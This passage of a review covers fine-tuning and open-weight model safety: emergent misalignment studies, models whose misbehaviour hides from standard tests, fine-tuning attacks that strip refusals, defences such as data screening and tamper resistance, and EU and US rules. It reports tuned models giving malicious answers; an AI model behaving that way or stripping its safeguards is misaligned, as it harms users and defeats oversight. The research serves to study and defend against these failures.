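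The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One trained all the weights on 100 general instructions, while the other trained adapters on thousands of examples, mostly for a specific task. The recovery suggests that measuring early in training may show a model at its worst. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so customers would most likely use that version.

Some of the apparent safety losses in this research may be measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, the Qwen models often gave one-character answers to the safety questions too, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The hospital's tuned model might likewise reply "routine" to a request for help with a crime. The hospital can also easily set its software to reject any output other than "urgent", "soon" and "routine", but a customer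 who builds a chatbot can't do this.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also start to behave badly without anyone asking it for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. They called this emergent misalignment.

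In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

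Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it. The loss of refusals does not explain it either, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. The effect also appeared when the model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured wrong answers, even though a reward gives the model far less information than written examples do.

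*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to prompts from outside the training field. Across 168 prompts, with eight answers sampled for each, the rate was 26.8% for models trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice.

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions from the training field. For each behaviour, they compared its rate before training, $r$, with its rate afterwards, $r'$:

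$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, if deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, $\Delta$ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% of the largest possible rise. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, $\Delta$ was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was about 0.2 for four older Qwen and Gemma models, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained on good answers to the same prompts, and $\Delta$ then stayed near zero.

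The two newest models were the least affected, but this doesn't show that the problem is going away. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the adapters reached the attention matrices of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less influence on it. Gemma 4's average was low, but its value for deception was 0.425. Ministral lost almost seven points on ordinary skills, so some of its bad answers may reflect a loss of general ability rather than a harmful tendency. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, and every run used the same low learning rate.

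The study also shows that a short test can miss harmful changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers on the eight questions that most earlier work relied on, although discrimination had clearly increased.

### Personas or ordinary generalisation

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to see what training on wrong answers had changed. One feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, had become much more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them. They propose that imitating such a character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, and that the model also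 adopts the character's other habits.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer of each model, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. Prompting the original model to act evil didn't produce this pattern consistently.

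The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment rate. Misaligned answers from a model trained on bad medical advice rose from 4.5% to 15.3% after removal of the activation direction that marked misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced them to 1.3%.

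These results count against a single evil persona that takes over the whole model. They are compatible with a weaker version of Wang and colleagues' account, in which training strengthens a persona that appears mostly on prompts resembling the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona side by locating the relevant directions in a model before it is misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, support the other side. They also found that the original model's activations help predict which prompts will produce misaligned responses. Whichever explanation is right, a provider could use such predictions to choose test questions for each customer's model.

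Customers may cause emergent misalignment by accident if their data contain enough errors. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, while for code it appeared at 75%. The hospital's clinicians presumably mislabel far fewer than a quarter of their letters, and a wrong one-word label may not have the same effect as a paragraph of bad advice. But the persona feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, though the ordinary test showed no misalignment at that level.

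### Whether examples in a prompt do the same

Afonin and colleagues first reported that harmful examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this effect depends heavily on the model. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice, either as example answers or as quoted documents. The example answers raised the rate of misaligned replies to 64 broad questions by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, but the rate stayed below 1% with the documents. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

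A provider or an operator can counter harmful text in a user's message without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tested four cases in which such text led to misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message identified the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any of the four cases was misaligned.

In-context misalignment also affects only conversations with the examples in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning affects every conversation with the tuned model, including those of users who do not know what the training data contained.

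### How a fine-tuning service can defend itself

A provider can check the training file before using it. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful answers through three moderation tools, which flagged between 17% and 27% of them. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, flagged all 100. Better screening is therefore possible, but screening examples one at a time has known limits. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which the hospital might not be allowed to accept.

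Another kind of screening looks for harmless examples that weaken refusals. *DataShield* scores each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. A second paper with the same short title, *DataShield* (2026), removes the riskiest examples or excludes only the riskiest passages from the loss. It reports that the resulting models are slightly less useful than models trained on all the data.

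Providers can also mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. The rate always stayed above that of the original model. *DataRx* (2026) found that adding randomly chosen safety examples had very inconsistent effects on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

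A third defence restricts how the weights can change. SafeLoRA (described by Vishnubhotla and colleagues) subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. The difference shows roughly the directions in which safety training moved the weights. If a customer's adapter departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. This needs no extra data, but it assumes that safety occupies its own part of the weights. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety and skill can't be separated so neatly.

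Such limits can also make the model worse at its task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that its method preserves refusals much better than ordinary LoRA. In a test with harmful training data, however, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with the method than with LoRA, scoring 63.5% rather than 72.5% on school arithmetic and 74.0% rather than 80.2% on general instructions. A customer who pays for fine-tuning to gain a few points of accuracy might not accept that loss.

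Repair after training can be very quick. Seth and colleagues note that some methods patch a finished model in seconds if the person applying them has the original versions for comparison. The provider of a closed model has these versions, but the customer does not. Wang and colleagues repaired their misaligned GPT-4o with 35 further training steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, from an unrelated field, reduced them to 0.5%.

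But a repair may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models after developers had mixed harmless data into the flawed data or trained on harmless data afterwards. These models showed little misbehavior on standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. A provider that applies such a repair should also test the model on prompts that resemble the customer's training data.

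The last defence is to test each tuned model and refuse to run any that fails. Only a provider that keeps the weights can fully enforce this. A model that gives no harmful answers to 330 test requests could still give them to as many as 0.9% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. Testing one model takes little work, but OpenAI's customers had trained hundreds of thousands by 2024, and testing 200,000 would mean generating and judging 66 million answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that reliable estimates also require several training runs and a range of settings, which would multiply the work.

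### Whether to offer fine-tuning at all

The case for offering fine-tuning is that a provider can combine all these defences. It can screen the data, add safety examples, restrict or patch the weights, test the result, and still filter and record every answer. It can also reserve its most capable models for approved customers, as Microsoft does with GPT-5. Most customers have ordinary, mostly correct data, which didn't produce emergent misalignment in the controlled experiments and sometimes left refusals almost intact. If a provider stops offering fine-tuning, customers who need to change the weights will probably move to open models, where nobody can enforce these checks.

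The case for closing a fine-tuning service is that an attacker needs very few examples to remove a model's refusals, and no published defence has been shown to restore the original model's safety reliably. Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The harm from lost refusals also grows with what the model can do, so a failure rate that was tolerable for GPT-3.5 Turbo might be unacceptable for a model that can find security flaws by itself. A provider may also reasonably decide that checking thousands of small customers' models costs more than those customers pay.

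The evidence seems to favour a restricted service over either extreme. A service that accepts only labelled examples for narrow tasks, and tests every model before use, is much easier to defend than one that accepts anything. Hosted training interfaces such as Tinker are harder to defend because the customer chooses the batches and the loss function, so the provider could add safety examples only by interfering with the customer's training loop.

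No provider appears to have publicly given safety as its reason for closing a fine-tuning service. OpenAI's stated reasons were better models and cheaper prompting, although Tessl notes that the company had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as recently as 2025. Safety may still have played a part, but OpenAI closed the service gradually, which suggests that any safety concern wasn't urgent.

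## Safety when the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the defences available to a fine-tuning service. Anyone with the hardware can run the model, read its activations, compute its gradients and train it on any data. The developer has no usage records to search for misuse, no accounts to ban and no training files to screen.

### What a release gives away

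A developer can publish filters along with the weights, and a firm that builds a product on the model may want to use them. But a filter is a separate program, so a user can leave it out. Safety training is stored in the weights and comes with every copy, but a little fine-tuning can undo it, as with hosted models. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of popular open models.

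Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could comply with the US export-control order of June 2026 by switching two models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off a model already stored on thousands of private computers. The developer can delete its download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

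Published weights have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones, because attackers will have better fine-tuning methods and cheaper hardware, while the published copies will stay the same.

### Training a model for harm before its release

Developers have often tested open models by measuring how many harmful requests they refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore trained a nearly finished version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They did this before the model's release in August 2025 and kept the dangerous version private.

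The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and hardly reduced its general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on practice hacking exercises.

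The training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity exercises, and it failed them mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon.

Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The tuned model did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, but about as well on average in biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit. It generally scored slightly higher in biology than three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The researchers had not trained those three models for harm, so the scores probably overstate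 how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI then released it.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but like any attempt at elicitation, it gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The training dataset was fairly small, and the model had only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues also note that an attacker might gain more by resuming pretraining and adding the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI ran the tests itself and had an interest in being able to release the model.

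The reassuring result also applies only to a model from 2025, so each new release needs its own test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. That would put them level with closed models from December 2025 to March 2026, well after o3.

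A developer can also delay releasing the weights, which can't be undone. While Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small only through its hosted service, the company could still have withdrawn the model if outside safety tests had gone badly.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Keeping that knowledge out during pretraining might be a more durable safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

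Two filters screened the pretraining data for dangerous biology. The first passed any document containing fewer than two terms from a list, which was about 92% of the documents. A small language model then classified the rest as dangerous or ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every document the first filter had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

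O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related topics. The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options weren't shown side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains an adapter to scramble the model's activations when it processes dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

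The difference is plausibly due to how much new information each change requires. Refusing is a general behavior, so a few examples can change it across topics. Missing facts have to be taught individually, and each example contains only a few of them.

Still, 10,000 steps take little computing power. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about 100 dollars at three dollars per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions had cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. But they concede that nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need.

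The protection also fails if the user supplies the missing material in the prompt. In one test, each question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the attacker has already found the right document. This argument is less convincing when the document is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

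Filtering training data probably works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has been much less successful with behaviour such as toxic language, and hacking may be hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming knowledge. Removing only part of the material may not be enough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet its biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

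The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, and these experiments can't rule that out.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can instead try to make finished weights hard to retrain. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. It simulates an attack at every training step and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

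$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a collection of fine-tuning attacks and $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$. $L_{\text{harm}}$ measures how harmful the attacked model is. $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises if the model loses its ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

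Ordinary safety training makes the current model behave well. TAR also tries to find weights from which the usual training steps don't restore harmful behaviour. But the model can be trained only against the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, while a real attacker can choose different data, another learning rate or a new kind of adapter.

TAR did badly in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because two earlier studies had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports failures of both TAR and SEAM, a 2025 method that tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

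The published results don't clearly show which defence is best, because each paper chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by applying a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A standard test helps developers compare methods, but a good score doesn't show that a model would resist attacks outside the set.

A defence must also leave useful fine-tuning possible. A defence that blocked all retraining would prevent the hospital from teaching the model what its clinicians mean by "urgent", which was the hospital's main reason for wanting the weights.

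### How much risk a release adds

Since no safeguard reliably survives release, developers have to estimate how much harm a model could do without any. Many researchers prefer to assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Kapoor and colleagues argued for this approach in 2024. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds almost no risk if a dozen other models do it equally well.

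On this view, restricting one model may achieve little and lose real benefits. Much of the safety research on fine-tuning, including the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, depends on public weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so others could study them. Public weights also make independent checking much easier, because anyone can test them without the developer's permission.

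Public weights also increase competition, because many companies can host the same model. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cites lower costs in several industries. Hedlin adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so if American developers stopped publishing weights, users abroad would turn to models the United States has even less influence over.

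Critics of this reasoning can accept all these benefits and still object to the baseline. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills, experts consider 80 the danger level, and each new release adds three points. The seventh release takes the score to 81, yet every developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

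Comparing open models with closed ones can also mislead, because a closed model may have the same dangerous skill, but an attacker has to get past its filters without losing their account. The skill is much easier to use in an open model, where the attacker can retry as often as necessary and nobody keeps a record. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts might be noticed on a live system but not on an attacker's own computer.

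Marginal risk seems a good guide when a model is far below the danger level and similar ones are already public. Withholding gpt-oss would have deprived researchers and small firms of a useful model and barely hindered a capable attacker. The argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level, since no equivalent is available. A developer in that position can still publish later if it waits, but it can't take the weights back once they are public.

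### What European law asks of people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Someone who changes another developer's model might become the provider of a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission published its interpretation in July 2025 in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

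A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission compares the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}, \qquad C \approx 6PD$$

$C$ counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The formula for $C$ is approximate and applies to large language models that use all their weights for every token.

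One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters that its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens. The training took about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Suppose the hospital trains a LoRA adapter for this model with three passes over its 400 letters, while a company continues the model's training on 15 trillion new tokens.

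| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the original | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's LoRA adapter | 720,000 | $7.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.000002% | No |
| Company's continued training | 15 trillion | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 42% | Yes |

The formula slightly overstates the hospital's figure, because LoRA needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning. The threshold is about 17 million times the hospital's figure. The company would need roughly 106,000 hours on an H100, assuming it uses 40% of the chip's top speed. At three dollars an hour, that would cost about 320,000 dollars.

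Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, which generally means the most capable models, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise.

The company would have to document its changes (but not the whole model), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original were a model with systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of its version. Keeping the model for internal use might not avoid these duties, because the Commission considers them to apply to internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

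A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation requirements, as long as it doesn't charge for the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The threshold measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger. Training on 100 harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, yet it takes even less computation than the hospital's adapter. The person who does it would almost certainly not become a provider under the Commission's test, though other laws may punish what they do with the model. The rule makes more sense as a way to spare small developers paperwork, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as support for innovation. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of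 Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, evaluate models, and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, that could stop further official distribution but would not delete the copies people already have.

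### The position in the United States

The US government has so far left open-weight models largely outside its system for reviewing new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported on 4 August that the resulting framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

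*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies they were considering extending the administration's AI framework to open-weight models. In early December, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to these models.

The exemption spares smaller American developers some work, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that it also covers Chinese open-weight releases, the models that worry Washington most. Including them might not help much, because a voluntary review appeals to companies that want the US government's goodwill. One source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that."

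Some proposals would encourage safer American models instead of restricting downloads. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

A law requiring a licence to publish weights could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start.
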